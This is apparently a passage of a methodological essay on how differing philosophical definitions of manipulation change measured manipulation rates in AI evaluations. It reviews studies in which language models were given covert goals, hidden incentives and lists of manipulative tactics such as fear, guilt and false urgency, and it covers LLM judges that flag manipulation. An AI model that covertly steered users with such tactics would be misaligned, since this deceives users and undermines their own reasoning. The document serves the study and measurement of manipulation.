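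A definition that joins several accounts of manipulation with "or" includes the awkward cases of each. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition would cover pictures of the dangers of smoking, and even jokes that work by briefly creating a false belief. They would rather know about all such behaviour, including the kind that helps people. Such a broad definition is sensible for flagging behaviour for closer review, but less suitable for calculating a manipulation rate.

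The condition about benefit removes some of these cases. Kenton and colleagues judge benefit by the model's objective, such as the reward it receives in training, so that they can separate manipulation from error. Suppose developers reward a health assistant for each smoker who signs up for help with quitting. Its description of emphysema could then be manipulative, while the same words from an assistant without such a reward would not be. The definition doesn't require intent, but it does require the person to respond, so a failed attempt is not manipulation.

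*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts definitions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as planning how the influence will serve some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper also discusses a definition of harm under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it.

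Kenton and colleagues propose looking only at the objective. Carroll and colleagues think this will often be too narrow, since a model can also learn to manipulate by imitating internet text. They also warn that asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to answer yes.

Of the four features, only covertness closely matches one of the philosophical accounts. Carroll and colleagues discuss bypassed deliberation under both covertness and harm, and they treat faulty beliefs and emotions only as one kind of harm. A researcher could therefore rate the emphysema message on all four features without deciding whether the facts warrant the fear.

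### Google DeepMind's eight cues

Google DeepMind has tested manipulation on a much larger scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. In each, some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for police use of facial recognition. In one condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the goal without those cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards that favoured one side.

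The study's general definition mostly follows the bypassing account, describing manipulation as influencing people "by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Akbulut and colleagues also draw on the trickery account, adding that manipulation can work by misrepresenting information and that it induces what Noggle calls a faulty mental state. They hold that manipulation always does some harm because it fails to respect people's ability to deliberate, so their use of the label always implies criticism.

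Under the coding rule, a response counted towards the manipulation rate if it contained at least one of eight cues, which the researchers had chosen with the help of outside experts. An LLM judge looked for these cues in the model's responses in the policy conversations. The last column of the table gives invented messages that could be accurate and still fit the wording of the cue.

| Cue | Does the definition require something false or unfair? | Accurate message that could fit |
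|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Yes, an exaggerated or invented danger | None |
| False promises | Yes, a reward that is highly unlikely to arrive | None |
| Othering and maligning | Only where it concerns scapegoating | "That party's leaders have taken bribes." |
| Appeal to guilt | No | "You told your sister you'd have paid her back by now." |
| Social conformity pressure | No | "Nearly everyone on your street recycles." |
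| Doubt in one's environment | No | "That newspaper got last year's figures wrong." |
| Doubt in one's perception | No | "You said Monday, but the meeting was on Tuesday." |
| False urgency or scarcity | No, despite the name | "Applications close at midnight." |

The fear cue follows the trickery account closely. It requires both "excessive" negative emotion and an exaggerated or invented danger. A judge applying it correctly would therefore flag the version containing "nearly every smoker gets this" but not the doctors' accurate description of emphysema.

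The guilt cue covers making people feel that they have acted wrongly or harmfully, whether or not they have. Someone who has neglected a debt to a sister has good reason to feel guilty, so a coder using the trickery account would not count a reminder of the debt as manipulation, but a coder using the guilt cue would. The same goes for an accurate remark about what the neighbours do, or an accurate correction of someone's memory.

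The definition of "false urgency" is broader than the name. It covers pressing people to decide "by emphasising a limited timeframe", which describes many reminders of a real deadline. The judge may have counted only false deadlines because of the name, and the examples in its prompt may have encouraged this, so the definition's wording alone does not show how it labelled real ones.

A model that weighs evidence honestly will sometimes have to say that a source is weak, and doing so may fit the cue about doubting one's environment. One of the study's own information cards seems to fit it. The card's argument against taxing British private schools is that revenue forecasts often overlook how many pupils would move to state schools, which questions the reliability of other people's information, and fairly if true. Nobody coded the cards, but the researchers also ran simulated conversations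 in which the model had no side to argue and was helping someone decide. The judge flagged 1.9 percent of those responses, and doubt in one's environment was more prominent among the cues there than in the conversations where the model had a goal.

The general definition requires that the manipulator deliberately circumvent reason, but the judge had only text to code. The researchers had given the model a goal and knew it was trying to persuade, but they did not know whether it chose any particular sentence to get around someone's reasoning. A company that ran the same judge on ordinary conversations would know even less about the model's intent.

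### The measured rates

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of responses when the model was told to use the cues, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal. In simulated conversations, where another language model played the participant, the figures were 64.5 and 22.3 percent. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave, which is a reason not to treat 8.8 percent as a fixed property of Gemini 3 Pro.

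Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues with real participants. The fear result is odd because that cue requires an exaggerated or invented danger, and the model had been told not to invent misinformation. The model may have exaggerated real dangers without inventing any, it may have ignored the instruction, or the judge may have labelled some accurate warnings as fear. The published rates don't show which of these happened. They also combine fear, which requires a distortion, with guilt, which does not.

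More cues did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy experiments, compared with people who read the cards, those who talked to the model had 2.10 times the odds of changing sides when it was instructed to use the cues and 1.83 times the odds when it wasn't. The difference between these two conditions was not significant. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with maligning or doubt in one's environment. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt with people who were already resisting it.

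### What low agreement says about a definition

The judge did well on clear examples, matching the labels of two to five outside experts 94.8 percent of the time. Of the responses it flagged, 92.8 percent contained the cue, and it caught 93.8 percent of all the responses that contained it. If these figures all describe one pooled set of examples, the judge wrongly flagged between 4 and 5 percent of the responses without the cue. At the same error rate in the real conversations, about half of the 8.8 percent would be false positives. Error rates on hand-picked examples may not carry over, so this is a reason for caution and not a corrected estimate.

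The judge did much worse on hard cases. The researchers assembled up to 100 responses for each cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked people to label them using the written definitions. The new judge matched those labels 57.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Both are far below 0.41, the conventional threshold for moderate agreement.

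Agreement this close to chance does not show that Google DeepMind has the wrong definition of manipulation. The researchers deliberately looked for difficult responses, and two people who agree about almost everything can still disagree about those. Chance also has more effect on a small sample. And people may share a definition but lack the facts they need to apply it. Whether a response exaggerates the danger of facial recognition depends partly on how often the technology leads to wrongful arrests, which most people have no reason to know.

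The low figures suggest that the written cues don't settle the label in cases like these, so the result depends heavily on who does the coding. Researchers could find out why by reporting alpha for each cue and giving half the coders the relevant facts. If the facts raised agreement about fear but not about guilt, the disagreement about fear would have come from missing information, while the disagreement about guilt would probably be over whether a deserved reproach is manipulative. Further training could make coders label such reproaches consistently, but only by teaching them one side of the philosophical dispute.

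Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do because it agreed more closely with the experts, but an alpha of 0.15 is weak evidence for that.

### Fifteen strategies and a hidden target

The stated definition in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is much narrower than that of Kenton and colleagues. *CogManip* defines manipulation as "strategic and covert" influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. Influence therefore has to be hidden and also has to get in the way of reasoning. An open guilt trip would fail the first condition, and a secret commission that left the advice unchanged would presumably fail the second.

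The 15 strategies that coders look for widen the definition again. One is emotional blackmail, which includes implying that a refusal will hurt the user's family, and this can be done openly. Another is false urgency. Its description requires "groundless panic", but its operational rule covers phrases such as "must act immediately" even when the urgency is justified. The judge received both texts, and a true warning about a gas leak would fit only the rule.

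In the main experiment, 13 models each held 1,000 four-turn conversations with a user played by GPT-4o. Each model's prompt contained a hidden target, a profile of the user's weaknesses, and an instruction not to mention the target. Before each reply, the model wrote private reasoning about how it planned to reach the target. GPT-4o then read this reasoning along with the replies and scored each strategy from 0 to 10.

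The prompt asked for a plan, so a plan in the reasoning mostly shows that the model followed instructions. The judge also had instructions to count very small acts that the model had planned, such as one extra empathetic sentence, and not to give zeros lightly. Suppose an assistant reasons that a user worried about a mole will listen better after some sympathy, and then writes "that must be worrying". Its reply could receive points for manipulation even if its only aim was to get the user to see a doctor.

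Four models had average totals above 30 out of a possible 150. The three most common strategies across all models were flattery or excessive empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral. Both kinds of pretence are ways of hiding an objective, which the prompt had more or less told the models to do. The scores still measure something besides following the prompt, because the models differed from one another and GPT-5.4 scored well below the top four despite being one of the most capable.

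Another experiment casts doubt on how well the judge recognised pretended neutrality. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and for making users dependent fell, but its scores for pretended neutrality and pretended agreement rose. Yue and colleagues think this may reflect cautious phrasing more than harmful manipulation. The rise could also have occurred because the judge sometimes mistook real neutrality for pretence.

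People and the judge agreed only moderately. Fourteen annotators scored 1,680 conversations, with two people scoring each one. The correlation between human and judge scores was 0.459, which means they shared about a fifth of their variation. Yue and colleagues had first put every annotator's scores on a common scale, because some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120 while the judge's mostly stayed between 20 and 40. The correlation therefore shows some agreement about which conversations were more manipulative, but not about how manipulative any of them was. Yue and colleagues don't report a coefficient for agreement between the two people who scored each conversation. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the judge coded poorly or the people applied different ideas of manipulation.

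The benchmark also scores how well the simulated user resisted. Across models and scenario types, this score had a correlation of −0.89 with the manipulation score. The correlation is weak evidence that the manipulation was effective, because the same judge gave both scores and the simulated user had instructions to waver with a probability of 30 to 60 percent whenever the assistant hit a weakness.

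### Incentives hidden from the user

*The Hidden Puppet Master* classifies conversations by the researchers' instructions to the model, not by what the model wrote. In its main experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The four manipulative conditions gave the model a secret incentive and a list of tactics, and the two controls told it to be balanced. In two of the manipulative conditions, the incentive was to do something good for the user, such as encourage healthy ways of coping. These conditions still count as manipulative because the framework has researchers identify manipulation before they judge whether it is wrong, much as Noggle recommends.

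The framework's definition combines hidden influence with exploiting people's vulnerabilities and steering them away from rational thinking, but it does not require all of these features. It is therefore closer to a cluster definition than to CogManip's, which requires all of its conditions.

The list of 17 tactics includes fear, emotionally vivid stories and defaults, with no condition about accuracy. The doctors' warning about emphysema, the true story of the Harrises' flood and the pension form with 8 percent already filled in would all involve a listed tactic. This caused no problem in the experiment, because the list was used to give the model options, not to label messages. At each turn the model could choose one of three tactics or none. A researcher who used the list as a coding rule would be applying something close to the loose bypassing rule, and would label much honest advice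 manipulative.

The two human annotators agreed more on how far the model pursued a hidden incentive (alpha = 0.80) than on manipulation (0.61) or on which tactic the model used in each turn (0.47). This fits the idea that people recognise a hidden aim more consistently than they judge manipulation in general. But the first two figures come from only 17 conversations, and an assistant instructed to promote something may be easier to spot than one with a mild bias.

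An LLM judge given the same instructions produced ratings that correlated with the human ones at 0.57, but it was far more lenient. In the manipulative conditions, its average score for pursuing a hidden incentive was 2.17 out of 5, while people gave 4.54. A judge can therefore rank conversations in roughly the same order as people and still produce a very different manipulation rate when a cutoff score determines which conversations count.

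The researchers also ran earlier manipulation detectors on the conversations and compared the results with how much participants' beliefs changed. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the change, and the relationship was weak (0.137).

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, keeps only the hidden objective and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. Its interface flags tactics during the conversation and reveals the incentive behind them. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw these disclosures moved 78 percent less towards the model's harmful objective than those who did not.

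That is a far bigger effect than researchers have found from announcing a default, and on Strudler's test it suggests that much of the influence depended on people not knowing about it. But the interface also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative and explained the harm its incentives might do, so some participants may have stopped trusting anything it wrote, including the good arguments. Smith and colleagues had also made the model subtler after a pilot in which people often saw through it unaided, so the result applies to influence that was deliberately made harder to notice.

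### The requirement of significant harm

As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the ban in Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". None of these studies includes that condition. The ban on subliminal techniques resembles the strict bypassing rule, but a coder applying the article would also have to estimate the likely harm. A shopping assistant that conceals a £30 commission on a decent vacuum cleaner would probably fall outside the ban because the harm to the buyer would be small.

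Google DeepMind's researchers left this condition out for practical reasons. They could not ethically cause significant harm to participants, and before release a company can observe a model's output more reliably than its effects on users. They also point out that small harms to individuals may add up across a society. Because the condition was left out, their 8.8 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the model would break the law.

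None of these studies required coders to decide whether a model chose its words because they would help people see reasons, which is the test on Klenk's indifference view. CogManip's judge came closest because it read the model's reasoning. The table shows which account each definition or rule follows, and how it would treat the doctors' accurate description of emphysema if an assistant gave it and said that it wanted the user to quit smoking.

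| Definition or rule | Account it follows | The emphysema warning |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Bypassing, trickery or pressure, plus a benefit to the model | Manipulative if it bypasses deliberation and the model benefits |
| Akbulut and colleagues, general definition | Bypassing, with some trickery | Depends on what the fear does |
| Akbulut and colleagues, fear and false promises | Trickery | Not manipulative |
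| Akbulut and colleagues, guilt, conformity, doubt and urgency | Loose bypassing rule, limited to certain tactics | Not manipulative unless it adds one of them |
| Yue and colleagues, general definition | Hidden influence and bypassing together | Not manipulative |
| Yue and colleagues, 15 strategies | A mixture of trickery, hidden aims and pressure | Disputable |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master*, conditions | Hidden influence (hidden aim) | Not manipulative |
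| *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tactics used as a rule | Loose bypassing rule | Manipulative |
| Smith and colleagues | Hidden influence (hidden aim) | Not manipulative |
| Article 5 of the EU Act | Bypassing or exploiting vulnerabilities, plus significant harm | Not prohibited |

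## How the measured rate changes with the account

If the accounts disagreed only about rare messages, researchers could choose any of them and report much the same manipulation rate. But some assistants write warnings, tell stories and fill in forms all day, and the accounts often disagree about such messages. The rate under a rule $r$ is

$$R_r = \sum_k s_k\,p_{r,k}$$

where $s_k$ is the share of messages of kind $k$, and $p_{r,k}$ is the chance that a coder using the rule labels a message of that kind manipulative. The shares depend on the model and on what people ask it. The chances depend on the rule and the coders.

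### One set of messages, four rates

This example uses an invented set of 1,000 messages from one assistant, model A. The set contains 30 false claims, 60 accurate fear appeals, 50 true anecdotes, 40 unannounced defaults, 20 messages that openly pressure the user and 800 that give plain information. To keep the arithmetic simple, each account gets one rule, without the exceptions its defenders would add.

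- Under the loose bypassing rule, coders label the fear appeals, anecdotes and defaults, because these work partly by something other than reasons. They don't label false claims, which users weigh as if they were reasons, or pressure, since wanting to be left alone is a reason to give in.
- Under the trickery rule, they label only the false claims, all of which are deliberate.
- Under the hidden-influence rule, they label the false claims and the defaults.
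- Under the respect rule, they label the false claims, the pressure and half of the 150 fear appeals, anecdotes and defaults, on the assumption that the assistant chose that half only for its effect.

| Kind of message | Number | Loose bypassing | Trickery | Hidden influence | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Accurate fear appeals | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
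| True anecdotes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Unannounced defaults | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Open pressure | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Plain information | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulation rate | | 15% | 3% | 7% | 12.5% |

The highest rate is five times the lowest, although no coder has made a mistake. No message is labelled manipulative under both the loose bypassing rule and the trickery rule. Two coders who used these rules would still agree on 82 percent of the set, because neither would label the messages that use plain information or pressure, but their kappa would be about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

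Two rules can also produce similar rates while disagreeing on many messages. The loose bypassing and respect rates are only 2.5 points apart, but the two rules label 125 messages differently, an eighth of the set.

Combining accounts can change the rate further. A definition like that of Kenton and colleagues, which requires bypassing, trickery or pressure, would cover 200 messages, or 20 percent, ignoring their condition about benefit to the model. A rule that required influence to be both hidden and bypassing, as CogManip's general definition does, would cover only the 40 defaults, or 4 percent.

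Coders' errors distort the rate more under a narrow rule. If coders wrongly label 2 percent of the plain messages as manipulative, they add 16 messages to the count under every rule. The loose bypassing rate rises from 15 to 16.6 percent, which hardly matters, but the trickery rate rises from 3 to 4.6 percent, and more than a third of the messages counted as trickery are mistakes.

### A second model

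Model B has also written 1,000 messages, of which 90 make false claims, 10 make accurate fear appeals and 900 give plain information. Its false claims are deliberate too, and it chose half of its fear appeals only for their effect.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bypassing | 15% | 1% | B |
| Trickery | 3% | 9% | A |
| Hidden influence | 7% | 9% | A |
| Respect | 12.5% | 9.5% | B |

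A hospital that wanted the less manipulative assistant would choose model B under the loose bypassing or respect rule and model A under the other two. The hospital has to decide whether it is worse for an assistant to frighten patients with the truth or to tell them false things, and more data would not settle that question.

Sometimes the ranking is the same under every account. If model B's developers cut its false claims from 90 to 20, it would have the lower rate under all four rules. More generally, a model that writes no more messages of any suspect kind than its rival cannot have the higher rate, as long as coders never label plain information as manipulation. Researchers who compare models could check whether this is the case before they argue about definitions.

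Rankings also change with the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) used 13,590 scenarios to rank six frontier models by manipulation rate in six environments, from negotiations to tasks that models carry out as agents. The correlation between the rankings in two environments averaged 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Each correlation is imprecise because it compares only six models, but an average this close to zero gives no support for assuming that a ranking from one task holds for others.

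Zaman and colleagues found that when models had an incentive to misrepresent what they would do later, manipulation depended mainly on their instructions and on whether the incentives were binding. When models had an incentive to misrepresent a fact, the difficulty of the task mattered most. Both kinds of environment test for misrepresentation, so the study offers little guidance on which models rely on accurate fear appeals or silent defaults.

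### Messages and conversations

A researcher could also count the conversations that contain at least one manipulative message. If a share $R$ of messages is manipulative and the messages are independent of one another, the share of conversations with $n$ messages that contain at least one is

$$1-(1-R)^n$$

Over five messages, model A's rate rises from 3 percent to about 14 percent under the trickery rule, and from 15 percent to about 56 percent under the loose bypassing rule. The gap between the rules grows from 12 percentage points to 42, although the larger rate falls from five times the smaller to four times. The gap is widest for conversations of about 13 messages, then shrinks because nearly every long conversation contains something to label under either rule.

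Messages in the same conversation are seldom independent. A model that fails to sell a warranty with one false claim may try another, so manipulative messages will cluster. If every message in a conversation got the same label, the conversation rates would equal the message rates of 3 and 15 percent. With partial clustering, they would lie between these figures and the 14 and 56 percent above.

Akbulut and colleagues counted responses and found cues in 8.8 percent of them. Each participant who talked to the model had at least five exchanges with it. If cues had occurred independently across responses, about 37 percent of five-response conversations would have contained at least one. A reader who compares this study with one that counts conversations could easily mistake the change of unit for a difference between models.

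Neither unit covers everything people call manipulation. Barnhill (2022), in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, notes that journalists and scholars also describe elections and public opinion as manipulated, and that this may express the concern that someone is influencing a process they should stay out of. If a foreign government sent voters a huge number of plain, accurate messages during an election, all four rules would give a manipulation rate of zero, but many people would say the government had manipulated the election.

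### Missing information about aims

Model A's 12.5 percent under the respect rule depends on knowing that the assistant chose half of the 150 accurate messages only for their effect. Coders who see only the transcript can't know this. They can label the 30 false claims and the 20 messages that apply pressure, but they should answer "cannot tell" for the other 150. The researcher should therefore report a range, from 5 percent if the assistant chose none of those 150 only for their effect to 20 percent if it chose all of them that way.

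Collecting 100,000 messages instead of 1,000 would make a confidence interval much narrower, but this range would stay the same if the new transcripts also left out the assistant's aims.

Reporting a single rate instead of a range requires an assumption about the messages coded "cannot tell". Treating them as "not manipulative" gives 5 percent, but assumes that the assistant never chose an accurate message only for its effect. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 850, or 5.9 percent, but assumes that manipulation is as common among them as among the other messages, which are mostly plain information.

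Model B's range is only 9 to 10 percent because the coders are unsure about just 10 of its messages. That range lies inside model A's, so coders can't tell from transcripts alone which model has the lower rate under the respect rule.

To narrow the range, a researcher could investigate a random sample of the unclear messages, for example by changing the user's situation and checking whether the assistant still writes the same thing. Suppose 12 of 30 sampled messages were chosen for effect. The estimate for the whole set is then 11 percent, with a sampling uncertainty range of roughly 9 to 14 percent.

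Other rules need ranges for other kinds of missing information. Coders who don't know whether model A's 60 fear appeals are accurate can only place its trickery rate between 3 and 9 percent, even if they know that any false appeals would be deliberate. A hidden-influence rate would need a range if the researcher had not saved the forms and did not know whether the assistant had announced its defaults.

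### Whether manipulation works

Whether manipulative messages appear to change people's minds more than other messages do also depends on the coding rule. In Google DeepMind's study, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning and inducing doubt in one's environment were associated with more.

An invented example shows how the choice of account can change a finding. Out of 1,000 conversations, 200 contain fear or guilt, and 30 percent of the people in them change their minds. Another 200 contain maligning or doubt, and 50 percent change their minds. The remaining 600 contain none of these, and 40 percent change their minds.

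| Cues that count as manipulation | Changed their minds, labelled conversations | Changed their minds, other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and guilt | 30% | 42.5% |
| Maligning and doubt | 50% | 37.5% |
| All four | 40% | 40% |

From the same conversations, one researcher could report that manipulation backfires, another that it works and a third that it makes no difference.

Akbulut and colleagues had considered that a model's messages might predict their effects on people. A strong link would have let developers estimate the model's manipulative impact before release. The researchers conclude that there is "no clean mapping" between how often a model uses the cues and how much it influences people. They did not correct their correlations for the number of tests. The correlations also don't separate fair doubts about a newspaper from unfounded ones, so a reader who holds the trickery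 account cannot tell from them how well manipulation in that sense succeeded.

Some definitions of manipulation determine its measured success rate in advance. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't count failed attempts as manipulation, so a researcher who used it would find that all manipulation works. Measuring efficacy requires a rule that also covers failed attempts.

### Coding the features first

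A researcher can avoid committing to one account by asking coders about the features on which the accounts disagree, then using a computer to work out the label under each account. Barnhill recommends something similar for ethical debate. When people call an influence manipulative, she suggests, philosophers should ask which features prompted the charge, such as being covert, misleading or aimed at a weakness, instead of ruling on whether it is manipulation.

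| Feature | Question for the coder | Accounts that use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Does the message state or imply anything false? | Trickery, hidden influence |
| Proportion | Does it arouse more emotion, or attract more attention, than the facts warrant? | Trickery |
| Disclosure | Can the user easily find out who is influencing them, how and why? | Hidden influence |
| Aim | What was the message meant to do, and why does it take this form? | Trickery, respect |
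| Pressure | Does it make refusing costly or tiresome? | Respect, and trickery in Noggle's later version |

These five features are not enough for the loose bypassing rule. An accurate and openly announced fear appeal could raise no concern on any of the five questions and still count as manipulation under that rule. A researcher who wants to apply the rule needs a sixth question, about whether the message relies on anything besides reasons. Any list of features will favour some accounts over others, so the researcher should choose the accounts before writing the questions.

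Once coders have answered the questions, switching to another account takes almost no extra work. For example, if all 20 of model A's pressure messages got people to act against their own judgement, its trickery rate would rise from 3 to 5 percent on Noggle's Mistake Account, and nobody would have to reread the messages. Readers who reject all of the researcher's rules could compute a rate using their own.

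Barnhill discusses Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which built a database of undecided voters and sent them information about his positions on the issues they cared about most. Barnhill supposes that every message was true and informative. People could still disagree about whether this was manipulation, either because they hold different accounts or because they share an account but disagree about how broadly informed a voter should be. A single yes or no from each coder would not distinguish these two disagreements. If coders answered a separate question about each feature, the first disagreement would appear as a difference between the labels computed under each account, and the second as low agreement on one question, such as the one about proportion.

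Researchers have already used a related method for hate speech. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum*, as its full title begins, is a 2020 paper in which raters answered questions about ten components of hate speech instead of giving one overall label. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) combines their answers into a score with the equation

$$\log\left[\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}}\right] = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

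The left side compares the chance that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the label $k$ on component $i$ with the chance of the next lower label. The right side depends on the comment's hate speech score ($\theta_n$), the difficulty of the component ($\delta_i$), the severity of the rater ($\alpha_j$) and the difficulty of reaching that label from the one below ($\tau_k$). A severe rater here is one who is less inclined to give high labels. If one rater is a unit more severe than another, the more severe rater's odds of giving the higher label are about 37 percent of the other's.

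*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same approach and the same ten questions to evaluating language models. The approach could help with LLM judges of manipulation, which may rank conversations much as people do but score them far lower. If a judge is only stricter by a constant amount, the approach can correct for that.

But the equation gives each comment a single score, which assumes that all ten components reflect one underlying property. Accounts of manipulation differ on whether such a property exists and which features belong to it. Under the simplified rules, model A's fear appeals and model B's false claims have almost nothing in common, and placing them on one scale would in effect mean choosing an account. The hate speech researchers also removed raters whose answers fitted the model badly. In a study of manipulation, that could remove a careful coder who consistently applied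 a different account. It is safer to correct for severity on each feature separately and not combine the features.

Feature-first coding takes more work. Two coders who each give 1,000 messages a single label make 2,000 judgements, but if they answer six questions about each message, they make 12,000. They could save time by first setting aside messages that clearly look like plain information, but they might miss a default or a lie among them.

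Errors can also build up when a label depends on several questions. If coders answer each of three questions correctly 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will get all three right for only 73 percent of messages. A wrong answer doesn't always change the label, so researchers should check the computed labels as well as the answers.

Coders using this method must also still make the hardest judgements. Those who disagree about how much fear a one-in-four risk deserves will disagree about whether the fear is proportionate, but readers will be able to see that this is where they disagree.

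Cohen's work suggests a deeper problem, that people may recognise manipulation without being able to reduce it to features. In one of Cohen's cases, Gabby has no preference between options A and D. Daphne wants her to choose D and, rather than leave this to chance, gives her good reasons to choose B, then C once she is used to B, and finally D. Gabby reasons well at every step, but Cohen still thinks Daphne has manipulated her. An assistant could do the same by moving a user from a free trial to a basic plan and then to a premium one, with a sound argument each time. Coders who answered the questions for each message separately might find nothing wrong.

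One remedy is to ask the coders, after they have answered the questions about the whole conversation, how manipulative it seems overall. If many conversations seem manipulative but have no suspect features, the list of features is incomplete. The ratings would also help to show which features make people call an influence manipulative, a question Barnhill thinks researchers should study empirically.

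The last drawback is that a researcher who publishes six features and four computed rates has no single number to report as the main result. Akbulut and colleagues consider a detailed profile of a model's manipulation more useful than one score that nobody can interpret. But a company deciding whether to release a model still needs a threshold, so it has to choose an account or set limits on several features.

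### Fit to ordinary cases

Klenk distinguishes two standards for choosing an account. On the narrow standard, a good account captures all cases of manipulation and nothing else. On the broad standard, the practical and moral effects of using the account also matter. He does not say which standard should take priority, and doubts that anyone yet has a theory of how to make such choices.

One way to apply the narrow standard is to test each rule on cases that people largely agree about. One of Cohen's examples would count against the simplified trickery rule. A passerby asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but he is in a bad mood and says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks this is deception but not manipulation, because Smith makes no use of the passerby's psychology. If 60 of model B's 90 false claims were brush-offs of this kind and none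 of model A's were, removing them would leave both models with a trickery rate of 3 percent.

This standard is harder to use when people disagree. Klenk could find only one series of studies, by Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis, that directly examined what ordinary people count as manipulation. Osman and Bechlivanidis found that people's judgements of its impact and seriousness vary with the context. Klenk adds that ordinary judgements sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' accounts, which makes it risky to train a model to avoid manipulation on examples labelled by people.

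The systems that researchers want to measure could also change ordinary judgements about manipulation. Klenk imagines an AI system that convinces its users that covert influence is legitimate persuasion. If researchers then revised their rule to match what users thought, the measured manipulation rate would fall because the manipulation had succeeded.

Sunstein asks whether disagreements over the meaning of "manipulation" are about intuitions, usage, or the opinion of the majority. He compares defining the word to what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called interpretation, which involves judging a reading by how well it fits existing practice and how well it justifies that practice. On this view, a researcher cannot find the right rule by survey alone.

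### Usefulness and purpose

Klenk's broad standard lets a researcher consider whether coders can apply a rule. It also gives a reason to prefer accounts that don't mention intentions when no person is directing a system, since it is doubtful that the system has intentions. He compares accounts to searchlights because each makes some things visible and leaves others in the dark.

He also argues that definitions joined by "or" are awkward for designers, because a remedy for one kind of manipulation may do nothing about another. If model A's developers announced all 40 of its defaults, its hidden-influence rate would fall from 7 to 3 percent. But its combined rate for bypassing, trickery or pressure would stay at 20 percent, because the loose bypassing rule still applies to announced defaults.

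Which rate is useful depends on its purpose. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues that a legal right against manipulation risks being vague and too broad, so lawmakers should probably start by banning the most egregious practices. He thinks some manipulation is a form of theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. Suppose 10 of model A's 40 defaults sign users up for paid services. A regulator following this approach might count those 10 and the false claims that cost people money, and ignore the stories and the fear appeals.

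A safety team choosing messages for closer review has the opposite priority, because reading 50 harmless anecdotes wastes little time, but missing one dangerous message might cause serious harm. The loose bypassing rule alone would be a poor choice even for this team, since it misses every false claim. A broad rule that combines several accounts would work better.

For Barnhill's ethical purpose, whether an influence is manipulation matters less than whether something is wrong with it. A strict definition could do harm by leading researchers to overlook bad conduct. For example, a rule that counts only hidden influence would exclude a political advert that openly stirs up racist fears, and a researcher who looked only at messages labelled manipulative might never consider the advert again.

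Choosing an account by its purpose also lets companies pick whichever one gives their model a low rate. Model A's developers could plausibly say they care most about honesty and report a rate of 3 percent, while Model B's developers could say they care most about users' freedom from emotional influence and report 1 percent. Both figures would be correct. To prevent this selective reporting, researchers could commit to a coding rule before they see the messages, or publish the coded features so that others can compute the rates the company left out.

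### Degrees of resemblance

Cohen doubts that any definition will work. He sees manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that it has a set of typical features, none of which every case must have. Cohen lists ten:

- the kind of intention
- how intense the intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
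- the effect on the target
- acting for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- influence where people would not normally expect it

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. Many of them also come in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so there is no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence. The view handles some awkward cases well. A candidate's interview suit has few of the features, partly because interviewers expect it. Daphne's campaign has several, including a larger plan that uses Gabby as a pawn, which would explain why it seems manipulative even though every argument was sound.

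A researcher could turn the list into a score from 0 to 10, but any rate would then depend on the cutoff. If 160 of 1,000 messages have at least three features, 60 have at least five and 20 have at least seven, the manipulation rate is 16, 6 or 2 percent. Cohen's view gives no reason to prefer any of these cutoffs over the others, since on that view there is no sharp line. The researcher should publish the whole distribution of scores.

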